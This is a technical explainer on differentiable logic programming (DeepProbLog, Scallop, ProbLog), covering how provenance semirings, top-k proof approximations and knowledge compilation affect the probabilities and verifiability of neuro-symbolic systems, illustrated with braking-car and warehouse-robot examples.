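# Differentiable Logic Programs as a Route to Checkable Neural Networks

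## Networks, rules and four meanings of "checkable"

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, such as logical rules. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks work well on raw inputs such as photographs, for which nobody can write a recognition procedure by hand, but nobody can read the tuned weights as instructions. A logic program, by contrast, consists of if-then rules that a person can read line by line, but it accepts only structured facts as input.

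A differentiable logic program joins the two. The network turns raw input into named facts with probabilities, and the program derives an answer from them. Because a small change in a fact's probability produces a computable change in the answer's probability, training can pass corrections back through the rules into the network. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) argues for this whole family of systems partly on safety grounds, saying that symbolic reasoning inside learned components works by "enabling verifiable constraints on model outputs". People who work on these systems use "verifiable" to mean at least four different things, and the strength of the safety argument depends on which one is meant.

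### Adding two handwritten digits

The field's standard first example comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and the desired output is the sum of the two digits. The program has one rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. The rule doesn't describe what a 3 looks like, so a network takes one image and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. "This image is a 3" is a *concept*, a named intermediate symbol that the network predicts and the rule uses. The network that predicts concepts from raw input is the *concept extractor*, and the rules that act on its predictions are the *symbolic layer*.

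Two images give the program twenty input facts, each with a probability. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop*, work through the case where the sum is 10. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and each pair is a *proof*: a set of input facts that suffices to derive the answer by the rules. Write $p(i)$ for the probability that the first image shows digit $i$, and $q(j)$ for the probability that the second shows $j$. An image shows only one digit, so no two proofs can hold together and their probabilities simply add:

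$$P(\text{sum} = 10) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p(i)\, q(10 - i)$$

The same calculation for every total from 0 to 18 yields a probability for each of the nineteen possible answers.

The training labels give only the sums, not the individual digits. For a pair labeled 10, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability above. The derivative of that expression with respect to $p(3)$ is $q(7)$, so the higher the network's probability that the second image is a 7, the more strongly training raises the probability that the first is a 3. This is *output supervision*, training on final answers without labels for the concepts, which Li and colleagues call algorithmic supervision. It is useful because labels for every concept can be expensive to collect. The resulting digit classifier is also reusable. Manhaeve and colleagues trained on single digits, made a small change to the program, and tested the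 result on three-digit numbers. It generalized well, with somewhat lower accuracy because errors on individual digits compound.

Before DeepProbLog, Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen published ProbLog (2007), which extended the logic programming language Prolog by attaching probabilities to facts. *TensorLog* (2016) described a probabilistic database with rules whose inference is differentiable, and in *TensorLog* (2017), Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis compiled classes of logical queries into functions that run on ordinary deep-learning software. DeepProbLog then allowed a neural network's output wherever ProbLog takes a probability, without changing ProbLog's semantics. Exact calculation proved slow, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced Scallop, a system with a tunable setting that trades exactness for speed. Scallop supported recursion and used Datalog, a simpler rule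 language than Prolog for deriving facts from other facts. Li, Huang and Naik (2023) turned Scallop into a full programming language with negation and aggregation (operations such as counting).

### A car that must brake

Digit addition hides a distinction that matters a good deal for safety, and a driving example brings it out. A car has a camera. It must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and otherwise it accelerates. As a logic program:

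```
brake :- red_light.
brake :- car_in_front.
accelerate :- not brake.
```

A logic program treats anything it cannot derive as false, so the last rule yields `accelerate` exactly when neither of the other two rules yields `brake`.

In arrangement (a), the *derived-action* arrangement, a concept extractor predicts `red_light` and `car_in_front` from the camera image, and the program alone derives the action from those predictions. Suppose the extractor outputs 0.6 for the red light and 0.8 for the car, and treat the two as independent. The chance that neither is present is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the program gives `accelerate` a probability of 0.08 and `brake` 0.92.

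*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) studies arrangement (b), the *predicted-action* arrangement, and is the source of the driving example and its probabilities. In this arrangement, a second network, the action selector, predicts the action directly from the same image. The rules become constraints on combinations of outputs: a red light or a car in front implies braking, and accelerating is true if and only if braking is false. If the selector outputs 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating, the forbidden combination, accelerating toward a red light or a car, has probability 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.276, which leaves 0.724 for the allowed ones. This 0.724 is a score for the networks' joint output and is not used to choose the action, because the selector has already chosen it.

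| Red light | Car in front | Action derived in (a) | Actions allowed in (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | accelerate | accelerate or brake |
| yes | no | brake | brake |
| no | yes | brake | brake |
| yes | yes | brake | brake |

As the top row shows, a selector that brakes on every image, even one of an empty road, never breaks a rule, because the constraint runs in one direction only. An "if and only if" would close that gap, but the selector could still output a forbidden combination unless something prevents it. Often the rules enter only as a penalty during training, as in a method called the semantic loss. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that the network then predicts at test time without using the rules, and that even a penalty of exactly zero in training might not carry over to new images. A rule applied this way is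 a *soft constraint*, whereas a *hard constraint* is a rule that outputs cannot break, whatever the network's weights.

The two arrangements are easy to confuse because their rules look almost the same on paper. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) traces the difference to two old views of logic. In the proof-theoretic view, rules are used to derive conclusions from facts, whereas in the model-theoretic view they restrict which combinations of truth values are allowed, with no direction from premise to conclusion.

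### What a check could establish

Someone who calls the braking car "checkable" may mean any of the following.

1. *Readable rules.* A person can inspect the rules and test them alone, with made-up facts and no network: enter `red_light`, and `brake` must come out. When Li, Huang and Naik write that Datalog's rules make programs "easier to write, debug, and verify", they are making a claim of this kind.
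2. *Rule-abiding outputs.* For every possible image, the action stands in the relation to the predicted concepts that the rules require.
3. *Proved properties.* A mathematical proof covers the whole system, network and rules together, over a stated set of inputs. Manginas and colleagues take a photograph and every image within a small distance of it, and try to prove that the probability of satisfying the constraints stays above 0.5 for all of them. Proofs of this type are *robustness verification*.
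4. *Correct concepts.* The symbol `red_light` is true when there is a red light in view and false when there is not.

A network can easily be checkable in some of these senses but not others. If the derived-action car had a broken concept extractor that output "no red light, no car" for every image, its rules would still be readable. Every output would follow them, since the car should accelerate when there is no red light and no car. Robustness would be trivial to prove, because no change to the image would alter the action. But the car would drive through every red light, because it would always accelerate.

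Choosing a better property to prove does not avoid the problem. Marconato and colleagues discuss verifying, for example, that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The proof needs a way to represent "pedestrian", and if it uses the system's own learned concept, any flaw in that concept carries over to the proof.

### The case for the approach, premise by premise

The hope behind differentiable logic programs is that a person could judge a system's behavior by reading a page of rules. Set out as an argument, it runs:

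1. The rules express what their authors want.
2. The output follows from the concepts by the rules.
3. The computation is faithful to the rules' stated semantics.
4. The concepts are correct.
5. Therefore the system's behavior can be checked by checking the rules.

Each of the four premises can fail while the other three hold.

**Premise 1** fails when the rules leave something out, as the three driving rules leave out pedestrians. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) gives a less artificial example. In CLUTRR, one of its tests, the task is to work out how two people in a short story are related. In one story, a general-purpose language model extracted the family relations correctly, but the hand-written program could not derive an answer from them.

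Premise 2 fails in the predicted-action arrangement whenever the selector outputs `accelerate` while the detector outputs `red_light`. It holds by construction in the derived-action arrangement.

**Premise 3** concerns the arithmetic. Scallop commonly keeps only the $k$ most likely proofs of each answer. Suppose the extractor outputs 0.4 for a red light and 0.45 for a car in front. The exact probability of `brake` is 1 − 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.67. With $k = 1$, the program keeps only the proof from the car, and the probability of `brake` drops to 0.45. Because this is below one half, the decision may flip even though the rules are unchanged. The approximation often does no harm. On two-digit addition, Li and colleagues reached 97.46% accuracy with $k = 1$, the best result of the four values they tried. But benchmark accuracy is an empirical finding that a reader cannot infer from the rules alone.

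**Premise 4** fails when the symbols do not match their names. A car that systematically confuses red lights with cars in front still brakes when it should, so the fault is not visible in its final answers. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

The premises can fail separately, but one failure can also cause another. In the CLUTRR story, the network that Stein and colleagues had trained through Scallop reached the correct answer by predicting a false family relation, which happened to be what the incomplete program needed. Output supervision rewards correct answers, so when the rules are wrong (a failure of premise 1), training can distort the concepts to compensate. For the braking car, if the training labels include stops for pedestrians, the easiest way to fit them with these three rules is to output `red_light` whenever a pedestrian appears.

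### Two systems to compare with

Whether a differentiable logic program is easier to check depends on what it is compared with. The obvious alternative is an *end-to-end network*, which maps input directly to output, such as a camera image to an action, with no written rules in between. For digit addition, Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a network that received both images at once and chose among the nineteen possible sums. The network learned more slowly and scored lower. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, made this sort of comparison more controlled by using the same image-processing network in both systems and changing only the reasoning part. They found advantages for the logic program in robustness and related measures, "but not across the board". An end-to-end network has no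 rules to read or named concepts to inspect, but robustness proofs are still possible for it, and verification methods for plain networks came first.

The second alternative, a separately trained classifier followed by ordinary code, is harder to beat. For example, a developer can train a network on labeled digits, then add its two answers in Python. Manginas and colleagues built their own addition system much like this, training a digit recognizer on 60,000 labeled images to 98% accuracy before attaching the rules of addition. Li and colleagues classify this pattern as "symbolic inference", where a program runs on a network's outputs but sends no training signal back. Chiatti and colleagues observe that industry has worked this way for a decade, surrounding networks with procedural "glue code", and that the lack of formal neuro-symbolic methods has not stopped companies from shipping products.

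Large pretrained models have strengthened this alternative, because a prompt can now replace training the classifier. Stein and colleagues tested prompted models combined with a program against two trained systems, Scallop and a similar one, on five benchmarks. The better of the two trained systems led by 11 to 31 percentage points on three benchmarks and trailed by 15 and 39 points on the other two. The prompted models dated from early 2025 or earlier, and larger ones generally did better.

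Ordinary code has many of the properties argued for above and takes little effort. Its rules are readable, its output follows from the concepts, and the programming language defines what it computes. But it can lose information. In the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.45, code that first rounds each concept to true or false would accelerate, while exact reasoning favors braking. A programmer can avoid this by carrying the probabilities through the code, without any training through the rules.

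The differentiable program's distinctive advantage is that it can learn concepts without concept labels. But going without labels makes the network harder to check, because a developer would also use them to test premise 4. A team that never collects any has no direct way to find out whether `red_light` means red light.

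## How provenance semirings make Datalog differentiable

A Datalog rule determines which facts follow from which others, but not how likely a conclusion is when its premises are uncertain. In Scallop, the programmer sets that separately by choosing a *provenance* structure, which defines the record the engine attaches to each fact and how the engine combines those records when it derives new facts. Scallop has eighteen such structures built in. The same rules can give different probabilities and training signals under each one, so whether the computation is faithful to the rules depends on this choice, which isn't part of the rules themselves.

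Four uncertain facts are enough to show the effect. Suppose a network watches a warehouse through cameras and estimates which passages are open to a robot. The robot can reach a hazard by passage e1 and then e2, or by e1, then e3, then e4:

```
danger :- e1, e2.
danger :- e1, e3, e4.
```

The network outputs 0.9 for e1, 0.5 for e2, 0.8 for e3 and 0.7 for e4. Each passage is independently open or closed, which makes sixteen combinations. Five of them let the robot through, with a total probability of 0.702. Anyone who sees a number beside `danger` will assume it is this probability.

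### Tags that add and multiply

The theory comes from database research. Researchers had been annotating database entries for different purposes, such as counting duplicates, handling uncertain entries and tracing an answer to its sources. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) noticed that the calculations were similar and gave one construction that covers them all. Every input fact carries a tag. When a rule uses several facts jointly, the engine multiplies their tags, and when a fact has several derivations, the engine adds the tags of the derivations. "Multiply" and "add" can stand for any two operations that form a commutative semiring.

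A *commutative semiring* is a set $K$ with operations $+$ and $\cdot$ and two special elements, 0 and 1, such that for all $a$, $b$ and $c$ in $K$:

$$a+b=b+a,\qquad (a+b)+c=a+(b+c),\qquad a+0=a$$

$$a\cdot b=b\cdot a,\qquad (a\cdot b)\cdot c=a\cdot(b\cdot c),\qquad a\cdot 1=a$$

$$a\cdot(b+c)=a\cdot b+a\cdot c,\qquad a\cdot 0=0$$

These are the laws of school arithmetic without subtraction or division. The tag 0 marks a fact as absent, and 1 marks it as present without qualification. Green and colleagues proved that the usual identities of database algebra, such as being able to join tables in any order, hold for tagged tables exactly when the tags form a commutative semiring. Database engines use those identities to rearrange queries so that they run faster. If the laws hold, the rearrangement can't change the tags.

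For the robot, the tag of `danger` is e1·e2 + e1·e3·e4 in every semiring. What it means depends on the tags and operations.

| Tags | "Add" | "Multiply" | Tags of e1, e2, e3, e4 | Tag of `danger` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false | or | and | all true | true: the hazard is reachable |
| whole numbers | + | × | all 1 | 2: the number of derivations |
| costs, including ∞ | minimum | + | all 1 | 2: the passages on the shortest route |
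| numbers from 0 to 1 | maximum | minimum | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7: the weakest passage on the best route |

The most general record leaves the expression unevaluated. Its tags are polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and their variables are the names of the input facts. Green and colleagues proved that an engine can run a non-recursive query once with these polynomials, then substitute tags from any commutative semiring and get the same result as if it had used those tags from the start. Every row of the table can therefore be computed from the same polynomial.

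The polynomial is also a good audit record because it shows how closing a passage would affect the danger. Setting e1 to 0 gives 0, so closing e1 removes the danger. Setting e2 to 0 leaves e1·e3·e4, so closing e2 leaves the longer route. Older methods only listed the facts that contributed to an answer, which for `danger` would be all four passages, with no way to distinguish these effects from the list.

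The same pattern extends well beyond Datalog. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2024) shows that many if not most extensions of probabilistic logic programming, including neural ones, amount to labeling facts with semiring elements and replacing "or" and "and" with addition and multiplication.

### What recursion requires

Nobody would write one rule per route for a large building. Two recursive rules cover every route at once:

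```
path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
path(X, Y) :- path(X, Z), edge(Z, Y).
```

The engine applies the rules in rounds. An ordinary Datalog engine stops when a round yields no new facts, but this is too early when facts carry tags. With the maximum-and-minimum tags from the last row of the table, the engine finds the short route to the hazard within two rounds, which gives a tag of 0.5. The third round yields no new facts, but it finds the longer route, which raises the tag to 0.7. Li and colleagues give a larger example from a maze game, in which the tag for a path past some enemies starts at 0.1, rises to 0.2 and reaches 0.9 in the sixth round, whereas untagged Datalog would have stopped after the fourth.

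Loops are harder. Suppose a fifth passage, e5, leads from the far end of e3 back to its start, so that the robot can circle any number of times before moving on. Write $x$ for the tag of reaching the junction after e1. The robot gets there either directly or from the junction itself by way of e3 and e5:

$$x = e_1 + x\cdot e_3\cdot e_5 = e_1 + e_1 e_3 e_5 + e_1 (e_3 e_5)^2 + \cdots$$

With whole-number tags of 1, this sum is infinite because there are infinitely many derivations. With probabilities as tags, 0.5 for e5, and ordinary arithmetic, the sum converges to 0.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.5, which is too large to be a probability. Replacing addition with maximum and multiplication with minimum gives 0.9 from the first round on.

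Green and colleagues require the semiring to be *ω-continuous* so that such sums have a value. This means that increasing sequences of tags have limits, and both operations preserve those limits. The semiring of polynomials is not ω-continuous, so for recursive programs the general record is a formal power series, which is like a polynomial but may have infinitely many terms and infinite coefficients. They also give an algorithm that decides whether each answer's record is finite.

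A sum that exists in the limit is of little use to an engine that has to stop. Scallop therefore asks for a further law, *absorption*:

$$t_1 + (t_1\cdot t_2) = t_1$$

The law means that a derivation adds nothing if it uses everything another derivation uses and something more. A derivation that circles through e3 and e5 before continuing is one example, so e1 + e1·e3·e5 simplifies to e1, which removes the loop. The law doesn't guarantee that every program halts, because Scallop also allows rules that create new values, for example by adding numbers, and these rules can generate new facts forever. But Li and colleagues note that when tags are combined with maximum and minimum, any program that halts without tags also halts with them.

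### Why probabilities cannot simply serve as tags

Using the network's probabilities as tags, with ordinary addition and multiplication, gives the wrong probability for `danger`. The short route gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the long one gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, which add up to 0.954. The correct probability is 0.702.

Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010), in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, explain the error with a similar path problem. If all four passages are open, both routes work, and the sum counts that combination twice. Their remedy is to make the alternatives exclude each other. The long route should count only where the short one is closed, and given that e1 is open, this means that e2 is closed:

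$$0.45 + 0.504\times(1-0.5) = 0.702$$

The correction uses the fact that both routes start with e1. If they had shared no passage, the same probabilities of 0.45 and 0.504 would have combined to about 0.727. No formula that uses only the two route probabilities can be right in both cases, so the tag has to record which facts each route uses. Exact systems do this by carrying a logical formula through the derivation and converting it to a number at the end. This conversion, called *weighted model counting*, adds up the probabilities of all truth assignments that make the formula true. It can become extremely slow, which is why people use alternatives.

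Plain addition is exact when the proofs exclude each other, as they do in digit addition.

### Negation, counting and gradients in Scallop

Green and colleagues treated queries without negation. Scallop extends their two operations with tag negation and a test for whether a tag has settled. It allows only *stratified* negation, meaning that a relation may not depend on its own negation, even through a chain of other rules. The compiler therefore rejects a rule such as "something is true if nothing is true".

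Where ordinary Datalog would delete a fact, Scallop keeps it with a reduced tag. In the maze game, a cell is safe if it contains no enemy. If the network gives an enemy in that cell a probability of 0.8, the cell remains in the list of safe cells with a tag of 0.2. For the robot, the useful negation is:

```
proceed :- not danger.
```

Its exact probability is 1 − 0.702 = 0.298.

Aggregation works the same way but involves more cases. To count the open passages, the engine has to consider all sixteen combinations, and in general $2^n$ for $n$ uncertain facts. Some structures allow a faster but cruder count. Using maximum and minimum, Li and colleagues count in roughly the time it takes to sort the facts. For the robot, this method assigns 0.5 to both "three passages are open" and "four are open", while the exact probabilities are 0.451 and 0.252.

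To train a network through the rules, Scallop also needs the derivative of each answer with respect to each input probability. It computes these derivatives by using *dual numbers* as tags, or as the weights in the final count. A dual number pairs a value with a list of derivatives, one for each input. Passage e1 starts as 0.9 with the list (1, 0, 0, 0), and e2 as 0.5 with (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying them by the product rule of calculus gives 0.45 with (0.5, 0.9, 0, 0), so a small increase in e1 raises the short route's probability by half as much, and a small increase in e2 raises it by nine tenths as much. When the derivation is finished, ordinary deep-learning software backpropagates the derivatives to the network's weights.

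### Four answers from the same two rules

Li and colleagues describe three of Scallop's eight differentiable structures in detail. The table compares them with exact inference. The last four columns give the derivative of the result with respect to each passage, which is the training signal that passage receives.

| Structure | `danger` | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.702 | 0.78 | 0.396 | 0.315 | 0.36 |
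| max-min | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| add-mult | 0.954 | 1.06 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| top-1 proof | 0.504 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that the exact derivative for a fact is the probability of the answer if the fact is true, minus the probability if it is false. The robot reaches the hazard with probability 0.9 if e2 is open and 0.504 if it is closed, so the derivative for e2 is 0.396. All four passages affect the probability of reaching the hazard, so all four have nonzero derivatives.

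**Max-min** scores a route by its weakest passage and an answer by its best route. It is very fast, and its result here is within 0.002 of the exact value, but only by luck. If the long route were the only one, max-min would still give 0.7, which is too high because the probability would be 0.504. With four separate one-passage routes of 0.5 each, it would give 0.5, which is too low because the probability would be about 0.94. Li and colleagues describe these tags as approximations, not true probabilities. Only e4, the weakest passage on the best route, receives any training signal.

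Max-min gradients are a poor guide on realistic formulas. Maene and colleagues compared approximate gradients with exact ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Max-min averaged about 0.1 on formulas from three years of a model-counting competition. On a set of logical requirements for self-driving cars, it scored 0.19, while a method that uses only the most probable explanation scored 0.61.

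**Add-mult** adds and multiplies as in ordinary arithmetic and cuts any total above 1 down to 1. Without negation, summing over all proofs can overstate the probability but not understate it. Its derivative of 1.06 for e1 is a sign that something is off, because a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The cut has a stranger effect. Here is the robot's program again, with the shared passage factored out:

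```
danger :- e1, onward.
onward :- e2.
onward :- e3, e4.
```

Logically nothing has changed, but `onward` now gets 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06, which the engine cuts to 1, and `danger` gets 0.9 instead of 0.954. Because of the cut, multiplication no longer distributes over addition, so the tags don't form a semiring and equivalent programs can produce different numbers. Add-mult also lacks absorption. To avoid running forever, Scallop treats add-mult tags as settled from the start and stops when no new facts appear, so on recursive rules the total can omit derivations that another round would find.

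**Top-k proofs**, the approximation from the braking example, stores formulas and trims them to the $k$ most probable proofs after every operation. Li and colleagues built it into Scallop's first version, for Datalog without negation. With $k = 1$, the robot's program keeps the long route (0.504) and drops the short one (0.45), so e2 receives no training signal. If the robot in a training example reached the hazard through e2, training raises the probabilities of e3 and e4, and the network learns nothing about e2. With $k = 2$, the program keeps both routes, so its result is exact.

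The effect of dropping proofs depends on how many there are. Two-digit addition has at most ten proofs per sum, and keeping one was enough. With four digits, a sum can have 670 proofs, and accuracy was 47% with $k = 1$ and 95% with $k = 3$. The paper on the first version proves that cutting at every step leaves exactly the $k$ best proofs overall, provided that no facts exclude each other. The ten possible readings of a digit do exclude each other, so the guarantee doesn't hold for them. A proof that survives an early cut may later contradict itself, after the engine has discarded a better one.

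Tracking a single proof is common in practice. Li and colleagues do this for their maze-playing agent, though they suggest $k = 3$ as a general starting point. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) moves Scallop's kind of reasoning onto graphics processors, with seven built-in semirings, and reports that one proof per fact is enough for many programs.

### An alarm that stays silent

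Suppose a supervisor stops the robot whenever the probability of `danger` exceeds 0.6. The exact value, 0.702, is above this threshold, and so are the max-min and add-mult values. Top-1 gives 0.504, so the supervisor would not stop the robot, even though the rules are correct and we assume the network's four probabilities are too.

The direction of this error is at least predictable. Kimmig and colleagues point out that adding a proof never lowers the probability of an answer, so a subset of the proofs always gives a lower bound. A top-1 result of 0.65 would therefore have justified the alarm, but a result below the limit doesn't show that the true probability is also below it. For a query that names a hazard, the error is dangerous because it can lead to missed alarms, while for a query that names a safe condition and uses no negation, it would be on the cautious side.

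Li and colleagues proved for the first version of Scallop that the error is at most the sum of the probabilities of the dropped proofs. Here that sum is 0.45, so the true value lies between 0.504 and 0.954.

ProbLog had a tighter method a decade earlier. Its search for proofs abandons any route whose probability falls below a threshold. The completed routes give a lower bound, and counting the abandoned routes as successes too gives an upper bound. With a threshold of 0.75, the search abandons the short route at e2 and the long one at e3, and the bounds are 0 and 0.81. With a threshold of 0.5, it completes the long route, and the bounds become 0.504 and 0.702. The limit of 0.6 still lies between them, so the search has to continue. An alarm that used these bounds would show that the probability could still be above or below the limit, whereas top-1 returns a single number with no sign of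 that uncertainty.

Negation removes the one-sided bound. To evaluate `proceed`, Scallop negates the formula for `danger`, rewrites the result as a list of proofs, and again keeps the best $k$. With $k = 1$, the formula it has kept for `danger` is "e1, e3 and e4 are all open". The negation has three proofs: e1 is closed (0.1), e3 is closed (0.2), or e4 is closed (0.3). Scallop keeps the last one and returns 0.3.

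Dropping a route to the hazard before the negation raises the estimated probability of `proceed`, and dropping a way of being safe after the negation lowers it. Which error is larger depends on the probabilities involved.

| | `danger` | `proceed` |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.504 | 0.3 |
| k = 2 | 0.702 | 0.235 or 0.22, depending on how the engine breaks a tie |
| k = 3 | 0.702 | 0.298 |
| exact | 0.702 | 0.298 |

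The value for `proceed` is slightly too high with one proof, clearly too low with two, and correct with three, so adding a proof can increase the error. The value with $k = 1$ can also be too low. If the network lowered e2 from 0.5 to 0.1, the exact probability of `proceed` would rise to about 0.456, while the top-1 value would stay at 0.3.

Top-1 inference can also make equivalent policies give different results. In exact inference, the probabilities of `danger` and `proceed` sum to 1, so "stop if `danger` exceeds 0.6" and "go only if `proceed` is at least 0.4" are the same policy. Under top-1 the probabilities sum to 0.804, and the robot goes under the first policy but stops under the second.

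How often this matters depends on how sure the network is. With outputs of 0.99, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 for the four passages, top-1 gives 0.960 and exact inference gives 0.961. Training tends to push outputs toward such extremes. When Li and colleagues trained a three-digit adder with $k = 10$ and tested it with smaller values, the differences in accuracy shrank toward zero as training went on. They recommend using a large $k$ in training and a small one afterwards. This is sensible for average accuracy, but the deployed system then uses the coarser approximation, which fails on middling probabilities. Unfamiliar scenes may well produce such probabilities, and a supervisor is most likely to need the alarm in those scenes.

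Li and colleagues compare choosing a structure to tuning any other training setting, where a developer tries several options and keeps the one that works best. Each of the three structures above performed best on at least one of their tasks. A developer may therefore switch structures to gain a point of accuracy, and `danger` may go from 0.702 to 0.504 with no change to the rules. A reviewer can check the logic by reading the rules, but to interpret the number beside `danger`, the reviewer also needs to know the structure, the value of $k$ and, with add-mult, how the programmer factored the rules.

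## Exact probabilities and the cost of knowledge compilation

With exact inference, a reviewer doesn't have to ask about most of those settings. The probability of `danger` is 0.702 however the programmer factors the rules, and there is no $k$. DeepProbLog computes exact probabilities by default. But computing time can grow so quickly with the size of the problem that training never finishes.

### Probabilities over possible worlds

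ProbLog defines its probabilities through the *distribution semantics*. A program consists of ordinary rules and probabilistic facts such as `0.6::red_light`, each of which is true with its stated probability, independently of the others. Choosing true or false for every fact gives one *possible world*, and the rules settle everything else in that world. Let $F$ be the set of facts that are true in a world and $p_i$ the probability of fact $f_i$. The world's probability, and the probability of a query $q$, are then:

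$$P(w_F)=\prod_{f_i\in F}p_i\prod_{f_i\notin F}(1-p_i)\qquad\qquad P(q)=\sum_{F:\ q\text{ true in }w_F}P(w_F)$$

When the car derives its action from the concepts, and a red light has probability 0.6 and a car in front has probability 0.8, there are four worlds, with probabilities 0.48, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.08. The car brakes in the first three, so `brake` has probability 0.92. The world with both a red light and a car in front has two reasons to brake but is added only once. Overlapping proofs therefore cause no double counting, and two programs that draw the same conclusions in every world always give the same probabilities.

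DeepProbLog keeps this definition and takes some of the probabilities from neural networks. In the extended version of their paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) describe two ways to plug in a network. A *neural fact* is true or false, with a probability that the network outputs. A *neural annotated disjunction* is a choice among several values, such as the ten digits, with one probability for each. The predicted-action arrangement, in which a separate selector network picks the action and the rules act as a constraint, needs both:

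```
nn(selector, [X], A, [brake, accelerate]) :: action(X, A).
nn(light_net, [X]) :: red_light(X).
nn(car_net, [X])   :: car_in_front(X).

violation(X) :- action(X, accelerate), red_light(X).
violation(X) :- action(X, accelerate), car_in_front(X).
ok(X) :- not violation(X).
```

The first line makes the action a single choice, so each world contains exactly one of `brake` and `accelerate`. If the probability of braking is 0.7, the rules hold with probability 0.724, as before.

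A programmer could easily get this line wrong by declaring `brake` and `accelerate` as two independent facts, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and adding a rule that exactly one of them must hold. The rules are satisfied if the car brakes and does not accelerate, or if it accelerates on an empty road and does not brake:

$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3\times0.4\times0.2=0.4972$$

The missing probability has gone to impossible worlds, where the car does both or neither. These worlds now have a total probability of 0.42. Excluding them and rescaling the rest gives about 0.86, which is also wrong. The error matters for verification because, with the faulty encoding, the probability would be below the 0.5 that Manginas and colleagues require, even on the unaltered image.

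Even the correct 0.724 is exact only if the three network outputs are independent. Cars tend to queue at red lights, and the selector looks at the same image as the two detectors, so their errors may well be related. If each output's probability is correct but any dependence between them is possible, the probability that the rules hold can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. It is 0.7 if the car accelerates only when there is a hazard, and 0.9 if the road is empty with probability 0.2 and the car accelerates whenever it is empty. A programmer who knows of a dependence can model it with further facts and rules, but exact inference will not detect it.

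### From program to circuit

Adding up worlds one by one is impractical for large programs because $n$ facts produce $2^n$ worlds. ProbLog computes the same probability without enumerating every world.

DeepProbLog starts by *grounding* the program: it replaces variables with concrete objects and keeps only what could affect the query. Manhaeve and colleagues give the example of two digit images and the query "the sum is 1". Only the digits 0 and 1 can add up to 1, so four of the twenty input facts remain. DeepProbLog then runs the networks on the images and fills in the probabilities. For the car, grounding only replaces `X` with the current image.

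Next, ProbLog rewrites the ground program as a logical formula over the input facts. For `ok`, the formula states that it is false that the car accelerates and there is a red light, or that it accelerates and there is a car. The probability of the query is the formula's *weighted model count*. A *literal* is a fact or its negation, and a *model* of a formula $\varphi$ is a truth assignment that makes it true. If $w$ gives each literal its probability, the count is:

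$$\text{WMC}(\varphi;w)=\sum_{I\,\models\,\varphi}\ \prod_{l\in I}w(l)$$

The sum runs over the models $I$ of $\varphi$. In the car example, five of the eight assignments are models. These are all four in which the car brakes, with a total weight of 0.7, and the one in which it accelerates on an empty road, with weight 0.024.

The third step is *knowledge compilation*. ProbLog turns the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes with a structure that makes counting easy. Kiesel, Totis and Kimmig (2022), in *Efficient Knowledge Compilation Beyond Weighted Model Counting*, define the two properties that matter most:

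- *Decomposability*: the inputs of an "and" node have no variables in common.
- *Determinism*: no two inputs of an "or" node can be true together.

Probabilities of independent conditions multiply, and probabilities of mutually exclusive conditions add. In a circuit with both properties, ProbLog can therefore replace every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition. The result is an *arithmetic circuit*, which computes the probability in one pass from the inputs to the top. The car's formula compiles to "brake, or accelerate with no red light and no car", and its circuit computes:

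$$0.7+0.3\times(1-0.6)\times(1-0.8)=0.724$$

Skipping the compilation gives wrong probabilities. The two rules for `violation` overlap, so the "or" between them isn't deterministic, and adding their probabilities counts some worlds twice, as it did for the robot's two routes. The constraint can also be written as two requirements, "no red light, or brake" and "no car, or brake", with probabilities 0.82 and 0.76. Both involve braking, so the "and" between them isn't decomposable, and multiplying their probabilities gives 0.623 instead of the correct 0.724. The product version of fuzzy logic, a common substitute for exact inference that takes less computation, makes this second error because it treats all requirements as independent.

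ProbLog compiles to *sentential decision diagrams*, a class of circuits with both properties. Each formula has exactly one diagram for a given arrangement of the variables. Combining two diagrams with "and" or "or", or negating one, takes time polynomial in their sizes, so negation needs no special treatment here.

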